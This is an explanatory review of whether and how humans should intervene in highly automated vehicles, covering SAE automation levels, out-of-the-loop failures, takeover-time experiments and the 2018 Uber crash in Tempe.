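# Should humans intervene in highly automated vehicles? The evidence and the disagreement among experts

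## What intervention means and why it can fail

A highly automated vehicle is one that can drive itself, without constant human supervision, in at least some conditions. Human intervention is any act by which a person takes over from the automation, overrides it or helps it past a difficulty. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether people should intervene. Some see a person within reach of the controls as the last safeguard against a faulty machine, while others see another source of error. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about values, but much of the disagreement arises because people use "intervention" for acts that have little in common.

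### Five acts under one name

Intervention can mean answering a takeover request, which is the system's signal that the human must resume driving, or overriding the system without being asked. For example, a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads, and cones close the lane ahead. If the system cannot handle the cones, it sounds a chime and displays a message on the dashboard, and the reader answers this takeover request by dropping the book and steering through the gap. If the system is handling the cones but the reader thinks the car is too close to them and grabs the wheel, that is an override.

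Intervention takes a different form in other kinds of car. In a car with simpler automation, which steers and holds its speed but needs the driver to watch the road throughout, the person should not have been reading. Braking for the cones in that car means correcting a system the driver was already responsible for supervising. In a driverless taxi, the person sits in the back, cannot reach a steering wheel, and can at most press a button that makes the car pull over. If the taxi stops because its software finds no way past the cones, an employee in an operations centre can look through its cameras and send it a new path, which the car then follows by itself.

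SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, illustrates "remote assistance" with almost the same roadworks example. In "remote driving", by contrast, the distant human steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. The legal term "remote intervention" is easy to misread, because the texts cited here use it for help that does not include driving. European Union Regulation 2022/1426 provides for a "remote intervention operator", who must not drive the vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French government. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a working paper for United Nations rules, uses "remote intervention" to mean help with tactical matters while the system continues to do all the driving. BSI (2023), the British standards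 body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance.

The risk of intervening depends heavily on whether the vehicle or the driver has to detect the problem. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf use "take-over" both for a driver's response to a request and for one the driver starts unprompted. A driver who answers a request can rely on the vehicle to have detected its own limit, but one who overrides it unprompted has to detect the problem alone. If that driver is mistaken, the override creates a danger where there was none.

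An occupant can also intervene without touching the steering. In *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars*, Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass (2019) propose that passengers use voice or gesture to command whole manoeuvres, such as overtaking a truck or stopping at the next car park. People who seldom drive will be out of practice with the pedals and wheel, so a command may suit them better. However, the proposal is a list of research questions, and Detjen and colleagues did not test it on passengers.

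Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls this design aim intervenability. A system has it if people can see enough of what the system is doing to step in, temporarily change its behaviour, and hand the task back. One of Herrmann's examples is a driver who takes control until the car has passed a construction site. This differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process and forces a restart, and from reconfiguration, which has a permanent effect. Some truck drivers switch off a brake assistant that reacts to cars joining from a slip road, then forget to switch it on again, which a temporary suspension would prevent by ending automatically.

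Herrmann also wants intervention to be rare and does not want users to monitor the system in detail, but holds that nobody can intervene without first seeing that something is going wrong. These positions are easy to reconcile in an office or a warehouse, where a decision can wait for review, but they conflict at motorway speed.

### Can, may, must, and who answers

"Should humans intervene?" combines four questions: whether people can intervene well, whether they should be allowed to, whether they should have a duty to, and who is responsible for the result.

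Answering one of these questions does not settle any of the others. Someone who is bad at taking over may still have a claim to stop a car they are riding in. A manufacturer can let occupants take the wheel whenever they like without requiring them to watch for situations that need it. A legislature can require drivers to take back control on request even if most would do it badly. And a court can hold a person responsible even if they had no real chance to act. That worry lies behind the idea of "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it and can answer for it.

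When a survey asks whether humans should be able to intervene in a self-driving car, respondents have to decide for themselves which of these questions and which of the five acts it refers to. Two people with identical views might therefore give opposite answers, because one is thinking of a stop button in a taxi and the other of a startled passenger who wrenches the wheel at speed.

### What each level asks of the person

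The SAE scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5, is the usual way to sort the duties. It depends on two concepts. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road and planning a lane change, but not choosing a destination. The operational design domain is the conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a system is designed to work.

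| SAE level | What the system does | The person's duty while it is on | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and the system all the time, and correct at once | A hazard that the system misses may go unanswered |
| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, within its domain | Stay ready, and take over on request or at an evident failure | The system drives on for at least several seconds, with no guarantee of a safe stop |
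| 4, high automation | All the driving, and its own fallback, within its domain | None | The vehicle brings itself to a stable stop when it has to |
| 5, full automation | The same, wherever a human could drive | None | The same |

The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can offer Level 2 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway jam. They describe the role that the design gives the person, regardless of what the person does, so a Level 2 driver who is texting is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". SAE International calls the levels technical rather than legal, and they do not determine legal duties, which differ from country to country.

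The definitions become hard to apply at Level 3, where the user need not monitor the road but must be "receptive". The standard illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people notice ringing without having watched it. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, a receptive user should feel it and act, even if the system hasn't requested it. The user is not expected to notice less obvious failures, such as the glass dropping out of a door mirror.

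*Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper from Britain's law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, describes this distinction as fine and as a problem in practice. Listing in advance every cue a user must be able to perceive is hard, and a user who does respond may have only seconds to take in the traffic, the type of road and its speed limit. The paper also reports an objection from Bryan Reimer, a human-factors researcher at MIT, that a Level 3 system must be good enough to recognise that it needs help, alert the user and keep driving in the meantime, but not good enough to bring the car to safety by itself. The commissions suspect that this combination may be rare.

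At Level 4, the person in the car is a passenger. The system may invite the passenger to drive, but safety does not depend on the passenger accepting, so SAE International does not count the invitation as a request to intervene. A Level 3 system disengages as soon as its user wants it to, but a Level 4 system may delay, and to reduce the risk of a crash, its designers may prevent people from taking over the fallback at all. The standard is therefore compatible with the view that intervention by an occupant can be hazardous, but does not endorse that view.

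"Highly automated" can refer to Level 3 or Level 4. SAE International's "high driving automation" is Level 4, and the United Nations resolution of 2018 on highly and fully automated vehicles excludes Level 3. But Bloomfield and colleagues observe that takeover researchers have mostly used "highly automated" for about Level 3, and Germany's 2017 amendments to its Road Traffic Act include Level 3 systems in highly or fully automated driving. The sentence "the driver of a highly automated car must be ready to take over" is therefore true at Level 3 but not at Level 4. Using the term for both levels is convenient, provided that writers specify the level whenever they discuss a duty.

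### How people fail at the task

The out-of-the-loop problem is psychologists' term for the loss of awareness, readiness and skill in a person who has stopped performing a task and only watches or ignores it. When the takeover chime sounds, a driver who has been reading has their feet away from the pedals and no feel for how the car has been responding to the steering. Several narrower failures contribute to this problem, and not all of them have the same remedy.

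Situation awareness is knowing what is around, what it means and what will happen next. The user who looks up from reading sees the cones at once but may not know about the motorcycle coming up behind. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission point out that a user may need to know about hazards shown on signs the car has already passed. A louder alarm would get the user's attention but would not tell them what those signs said.

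Vigilance decline is the gradual loss of attention in someone watching for a rare event. It is mainly a problem of supervised automation. After the car has kept its lane faultlessly for an hour, a driver who is watching the road can still be slow to notice a stationary van. According to the research that the commissions summarise, training people in what to look for only partly offsets this decline.

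Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. In 2018 a driver pleaded guilty to dangerous driving after moving into the passenger seat on an English motorway while the driver-assistance system held the car at 40 miles per hour. In milder cases, a driver misses an obstacle because no alert sounded, when the same driver would have seen it in a conventional car. Bloomfield and colleagues call this automation bias. They also cite a study of medical software whose users made such errors even though they stayed vigilant and said they did not trust the technology, so overtrust cannot fully explain them. Too little trust also does harm, since drivers who hear many false alarms may come to ignore the real ones.

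Mode confusion is a mistake about what the automation is doing. For example, a driver may relax on a bend without realizing that the system has switched off, and the car drifts wide. In one study that the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cite, participants who erred typically believed the automation was on when it was off. People can also mistake the level of automation, as some truck drivers have done by treating a Level 2 system as if it were Level 3. Drivers can easily make the same mistake in a hired car that has fewer features than their own.

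Loss of skill takes longest to appear. A driver who has let the car handle motorway merging for years may have to merge by hand when a sensor fails in the rain. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where recent flying predicts a pilot's manual performance but total experience does not. Drivers also tend to overrate their ability, so they may be slow to notice the decline.

### Why better automation can make it worse

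The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the human's part may become harder as machines improve. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

The second task is stepping in. An operator usually has to do this because the process is already going wrong, so it requires unusual actions and more skill than normal running does. But manual skill decays without use, particularly the timing and size of control movements. A once-expert operator may overcorrect, set the plant oscillating, and then be unable to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the operator's own errors. The operator's understanding of what the process is doing also lapses.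 Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant manually would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that people cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if it was installed because it decides faster and considers more factors than they can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Her last irony is that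 the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training that human.

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and her argument rests on reasoning and scattered studies rather than one decisive experiment. It applies unevenly to cars. A company can send plant operators to a simulator or have them take manual control for part of each shift, but it can't require this of car owners, and a motorway allows far less time to respond than most plants do. However, a driver whose car handles only traffic jams still drives by hand on every trip, so their skills should fade more slowly. Bainbridge's remark that the first generation of monitors relied on skills from their years of manual control may matter more, since future drivers may never develop those skills. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*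 (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisits her list, using case studies from three technology-dependent domains to look for ironies that persisted.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the problem in an experiment that later out-of-the-loop studies build on. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that draws its advice from stored rules, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness, and Endsley and Kiris judged that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss. Making decisions in a navigation task is quite different from steering around cones, but driving researchers now use the same design to measure takeover times. They hand the task to a machine, make the machine fail, and measure the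 recovery.

A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared several ways of dividing a control task between person and computer. Automating the execution of actions helped while the automation worked but harmed recovery when it failed. This is a concern for driving because automation takes over execution, meaning steering and braking, first.

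In test fleets, the safety driver's work also tends to become rarer but more difficult as the cars improve. A safety driver is an employee who sits in a test vehicle to catch its errors, and engineers then correct the errors that these drivers report. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the remaining errors will tend to be those that humans find hardest to detect and deal with.

Bainbridge proposed ways to avoid relying on human intervention in some systems. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she argued, the machine should do it automatically. Where failures develop too fast for a human to respond, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. Level 4 vehicles follow this approach with the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which a vehicle stops by itself when it cannot go on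 and nobody takes over. However, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission observe that stopping gradually with the hazard lights on may be safe in some circumstances but extremely dangerous on a level crossing or in the outside lane of a motorway.

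## Experiments on taking over and on supervising

A car cannot always stop safely by itself, so many designs still rely on a person to take the wheel. Researchers have tested this reliance in two kinds of experiment. In takeover experiments, which imitate Level 3 automation, the driver reads or uses a tablet until the car signals the driver to take over, and the researchers measure how quickly and how well the driver does so. In supervision experiments, which imitate Level 2, the driver monitors the automation, and the researchers stage a hazard it does not handle to see whether the driver acts.

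### From the chime to steady control

When the takeover chime sounds, a driver watching a film on a tablet has to notice it and look up, which usually takes about a second in an urgent takeover. The driver then has to put the tablet down, take the wheel and find the pedals, while working out what is wrong ahead and what is alongside and behind, and choosing whether to brake or change lane. After acting, the driver needs more time to steady the car.

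Takeover time normally leaves out that last period. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines it as ending at the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually define this input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Others measure only until the driver is physically ready to drive, which happens earlier. That moment reveals little about whether the driver understands the situation. In two studies cited in the review, drivers got their hands and feet ready in much the same time whatever the scenario, probably because these movements are close to reflexes. A driver can therefore brake hard before finding out whether a lorry is close behind.

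Even a driver who has understood the scene has to get used to the controls again. *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a car's steering ratio between laps of a circuit. Drivers turned the wheel too far or not far enough, even when they knew about the change in advance. Burnett and colleagues suspect that a period of automated driving has a similar effect, and that drivers can only recover their feel for the car by steering it. If so, drivers will always start using the controls before they can use them well, however well the car explains the situation.

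### Five seconds of warning or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, compared two warning times in a BMW driving simulator that moves with the simulated car. Thirty-two BMW employees let the car drive at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual search task on a tablet. The researchers had told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, a vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. The request to take over sounded at the same moment, when half the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7 seconds away. They could brake to a stop or move into the free middle lane. Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand and heard no warning.

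Gold and colleagues analysed 28 of the automated drives. With 5 seconds of warning, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With 7 seconds, they braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65. About half of the two extra seconds passed before they braked, which left the rest for the manoeuvre.

The faster reactions were generally worse. Three drivers in the 5-second group came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lane did not look over their shoulder first, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second crash. Drivers taking over also braked and swerved harder than manual drivers who had the same time. Their acceleration averaged 6.81 m/s² after a 5-second warning, compared with 2.89 for manual drivers, and 5.67 after a 7-second warning, compared with 1.78.

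The most informative comparison is between the drivers using automation with 7 seconds and the manual drivers with 5. The automation group had more time left after their first action, yet they manoeuvred about twice as hard. They seem to have lacked the knowledge of the scene that the manual drivers had built up before the hazard appeared. The samples are small, especially the manual group, which had only 13 usable drives. The experiment was also a deliberate worst case, with fully distracted drivers who had no reason to look up.

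### How much the average varies

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Near the lower end, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown, and their times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

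This range reflects motivation as well as ability. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong, and takeover times had a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that median takeover times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure, depending on what else the driver is doing. A slow response when there is plenty of time is therefore not evidence of a bad driver, and a fast response may reflect an emergency.

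Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one change at a time.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | Six or more |
| A device held in the hand | 1.33 s slower | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower | Five or fewer |
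| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s slower | Five or fewer |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower | Six or more |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster | Five or fewer |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | Six or more |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 s faster | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | Five or fewer |

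What drivers hold appears to matter more than what they look at. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices when they might have to take over urgently, and that a mounted display could be safer. They found no consistent effect of age, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with those of about 70. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly when they could wait, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. The evidence remains divided, since Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers were slower and another in which they were not.

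### Why the average is the wrong basis for a rule

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second. In 2.7 seconds, roughly the average takeover time, it travels about 97 metres before the driver does anything. In 10 seconds, the period that the international rules for Level 3 cars are based on, it travels about 361 metres, so a car that gives 10 seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle must detect it from at least that far away, unless it slows down before the driver takes over.

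If a rule allowed 2.7 seconds, the average driver would reach the obstacle just as they first touched the brake, and slower drivers would reach it before braking. In the 7-second group studied by Gold and colleagues, the average driver first steered after 3.65 seconds, which left 3.35 seconds, or about 112 metres at 120 km/h, to complete the lane change. The standard deviation was 1.33 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have started to steer after 6.3 seconds, with 23 metres left.

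Liang and colleagues define the "takeover buffer" as the time budget minus the takeover time. It is negative if the car reaches its limit before the driver has taken over. Takeover times are skewed, because nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second but some people take many times the average. Small or negative buffers are therefore more common than a bell curve would suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and the spread rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to lengthen the tail of very slow takeovers.

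Published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. A participant who never reacts has no takeover time, so researchers omit that person from the mean. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of drivers who have fallen asleep. Responses that extreme occur about once in 100,000 takeovers. An experiment with 30 participants would almost certainly miss them, but a fleet with a million takeovers a day would have about ten daily. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their own figures cannot show what time budget is safe.

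Liang and colleagues report that the safety benefit of a longer time budget levels off, and that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the scene, so that someone using a laptop in heavy traffic would get an earlier warning than someone looking out of the window on an empty road. Their account of how budget, takeover time and performance are related is still a hypothesis. Their review, which searched the literature up to 2025, still found no agreement on a general takeover time that suits all situations.

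### A week of simulated commuting

Most participants in these experiments drive for a single session. Burnett and colleagues, who worked with the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research organisation, had 49 drivers return to a simulator at the University of Nottingham on five consecutive weekdays. Each day they made a 30-minute "commute", during which the car drove itself at about 70 miles per hour along a dual carriageway. They could bring anything they might use on such a journey. More than 80 per cent used a smartphone, others read or worked on laptops, and cameras recorded at least one person asleep. Drivers looked away from the road for about 70 per cent of the automated period on the first day and over 80 per cent by the fifth.

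On ordinary days the car gave drivers 60 seconds' notice to prepare, then asked them to take control 10 seconds before the handover. Even with a full minute's notice, drivers controlled the car poorly. On Monday, about three seconds after the handover, the cars had drifted on average more than 2 metres from the centre of the lane, and after ten seconds they were still about 1.5 metres out. On Tuesday and Wednesday, drivers took about eight seconds to get back within the lane, and on Thursday and Friday they stayed inside it.

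The cars had been travelling in the outside lane and always drifted left, so some drivers might have been changing lanes. Burnett and colleagues doubt this, because the drivers then tried to return to the middle of their original lane. But their simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel sideways motion, which may have exaggerated the drift.

Repeated use made drivers better at some parts of the takeover and more casual about others. On Monday, 53 per cent were visibly startled by the handover, compared with 12 per cent on Friday. The share who had their eyes on the road at handover rose from 45 to 80 per cent. But the time drivers took to put both hands on the wheel after the first notice rose from 16 to 20 seconds, and slightly more of them went on using or packing away their devices. Burnett and colleagues interpret this as growing complacency. They also suspect that some participants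 had learned where on the route the handover would come, knowledge that would not help them with an unexpected handover.

On Thursday the researchers added an unexpected takeover, in which thick fog disabled the car's sensors and drivers had 10 seconds to take over instead of the usual minute. Drivers kept their lane better than on the previous three days, but they were less steady than when driving by hand earlier that day. Their speed varied by 1.9 miles per hour more, and their position in the lane by about 13 centimetres more. Burnett and colleagues suggest that the urgent alarm made drivers more alert, but practice could also explain the improvement, since lane-keeping after Friday's routine handover was not measurably different.

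Burnett and colleagues also used the car's display to prompt half the drivers to check for hazards before taking control. The others saw only an instruction to take control. During the fog emergency, 36 per cent of the drivers with the hazard prompt checked both side mirrors. Of those without it, fewer than 4 per cent checked the left mirror and none checked the right. With a separate display of the sensors' condition, drivers glanced at the road and got a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner. Neither display measurably changed how steadily people drove afterwards.

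### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

Supervised automation should avoid many of these difficulties, since a driver who has been watching the road does not need to look up and work out what is happening. Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), tested whether watching the road is enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the driver's path.

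The researchers used reminders to keep drivers supervising, and the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel. They also explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. Ljung Aust (2020) reports the same 21 crashes, and 55 drivers who did not crash, in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a presentation for Volvo Cars.

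Victor and colleagues infer that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, which was reasonable after it had driven faultlessly for half an hour. On this account, being "in the loop" means understanding that one has to act, and neither gaze direction nor hand position proves that a driver understands this. This differs from the usual out-of-the-loop problem because the drivers who crashed were in a position to know what was in front of them but were wrong about what the car would do.

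The 28 per cent crash rate applies only once the automation has met a hazard it will not handle, and the experiment did not measure how often that happens on public roads. Drivers on a test track may also be slower to intervene because they assume the researchers would not let them come to harm. But the finding undermines the common safety argument that a driver with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel is a reliable backup. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make sure the driver understands that it does.

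### Supervising on real roads, and monitoring the supervisor

*Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) for the British government's Department for Transport, covers 59 studies of Level 2 systems, 30 of which used real-world driving. It found that drivers using these systems generally pay less attention, are less aware of the situation and get more tired than when driving manually. In a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues (2022), drivers got worse over time at telling dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. They also raised more false alarms as the drive went on, whereas manual drivers raised fewer.

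Many people also misunderstand automated driving systems. Novakazi and colleagues (2020) tested a car that offered both a Level 2 and a Level 4 mode, and only 10 per cent of participants understood the modes and their responsibilities in each. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 700 people about Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and only 9 per cent knew that it could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Owning such a car made no difference to what people knew.

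Familiarity seems to encourage distraction. In a study of everyday driving, Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do something else while the system was on as when they drove manually. Kim and colleagues (2021) attributed nearly 60 per cent of the safety-critical events in their data to misuse, such as phone use or driving on unsuitable roads.

Some of the evidence conflicts with this. In a study by Shutko and colleagues (2018), Tesla owners kept their eyes on the road 89 per cent of the time with Autopilot on. Several on-road studies found that newcomers to the technology were as engaged as manual drivers, and most studies of mental workload found little or no difference. NatCen's reviewers suggest that novelty or the real danger of the road may have kept these newcomers alert. Many of the experiments were short and small, with a researcher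 present, so they were poorly suited to detecting habits that develop over months. Only one of the 59 took place in Britain.

The main technical countermeasure is driver monitoring, in which the car checks whether the person is still supervising. Some systems measure small turning forces on the steering wheel, but according to the Department for Transport these have had limited success. The review favours cameras that follow the eyes, head and body, and systems that track physical signs such as drowsiness. How well the car keeps its lane reveals little about the driver when the automation is steering. Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2017) found in a simulator that recording the brain's electrical activity could reveal declining attention. However, this requires electrodes on the scalp, which the review considers impractical for everyday use and potentially intrusive.

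A camera can detect a driver who is texting or whose eyes are closing, and an alert may bring that driver's gaze back to the road. But it would not have detected a problem in the gaze of the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track. Drivers can also be distracted while watching the road. In a simulator study by Hwang and colleagues (2025), listening to something else delayed drivers' responses. Hwang and colleagues propose that the car should slow down or change lanes when the driver's performance declines. This would reduce both the chance of a failed intervention and the harm from one. Some researchers go further and would have the human drive, with the automation stepping in only when eye-tracking shows that the human is distracted.

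### Danger, surprise and training

Critics of this research can fairly object that drivers in a simulator feel no danger and so may see no need to hurry. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* (Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton, 2018) reports that researchers repeated the non-urgent simulator study on the road with a matched group of drivers, who changed between automated and manual control about 30 per cent faster than those in the simulator. The distribution of times had much the same shape in both studies.

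Simulator times may therefore be too long, but the simulator setting doesn't fully explain why some drivers are slow. If the same ratio held for everyone, a driver who needs 10 seconds in a simulator would need about 7 on the road. A car at 130 km/h travels about 253 metres in that time. The ratio comes from takeovers without time pressure, so it may not apply to emergencies.

Liang and colleagues point to a larger gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can give very different results. The average time in 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But test cars typically carry safety drivers, whose times are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary owner who was reading would take over.

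Expectation, by contrast, shortens the measured takeover times. People who volunteer for a study of automated driving can guess that something will happen, and many practise the takeover beforehand. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, although people are about one second faster in their second takeover than in their first. An owner who has not had to take over in months would probably respond more slowly than these participants. The lack of danger lengthens measured times, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but not necessarily exactly. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute times.

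The evidence for training is stronger for some tasks than for others. The Nottingham drivers steered much better after a few days, and more of them checked their mirrors when given a simple prompt. The Department for Transport also cites a simulator study by Itoh and colleagues (2018) in which drivers who had learned about the car's display beforehand took over more quickly. It is harder to teach drivers to understand the system. Forster and colleagues (2019) found that some misconceptions remained after repeated use, and explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes that Victor and colleagues observed. Practice can make the movements of a takeover quicker and smoother, but drivers also learn from each uneventful trip to expect the car to cope.

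## Two test-car crashes: a driver who did not act and one who did

In 2018, two companies testing automated cars on American roads had crashes in which the safety driver's response was decisive. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber driver who was looking away from the road did not take over in time, and the car killed a pedestrian. In Mountain View, California, a Waymo driver who was watching the road took over quickly and hit a motorcyclist. Both drivers had been trained to intervene, so an ordinary owner would probably have done no better.

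### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there were street lights but no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras, one of which pointed at the driver. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

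| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | The automation | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Detects nothing yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Laser sensor (lidar) detects an unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicts a vehicle moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
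| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classifies the object as a bicycle, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in its path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
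| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Brakes |

The car slowed a little before the emergency only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. After most reclassifications it treated Herzberg as stationary, although she was walking across the road. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software expected her to travel along the next lane like ordinary traffic. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers to watch for such pedestrians.

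### What the design left to the driver

By the time the software detected an emergency, only hard braking could have helped, and Uber's design prevented it. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had added a one-second delay, known as action suppression, for emergencies that required braking harder than 7 m/s². During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the driver was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the driver that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

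Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car's factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, the automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of the variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

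Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had therefore given up an automatic safeguard that would probably have worked and relied on the driver instead.

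### What an attentive driver could have done

Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

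The driver was still able to respond to a takeover request. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came far too late, so she would have had to notice the danger herself.

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was in the area that drivers normally scan on a straight road. NTSB investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. Allowing for a driver who noticed Herzberg earlier, the NTSB put the time available to react at 2 to 4 seconds. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

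That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Two seconds is less than the average takeover time in experiments, although most of those drivers had been doing something else. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

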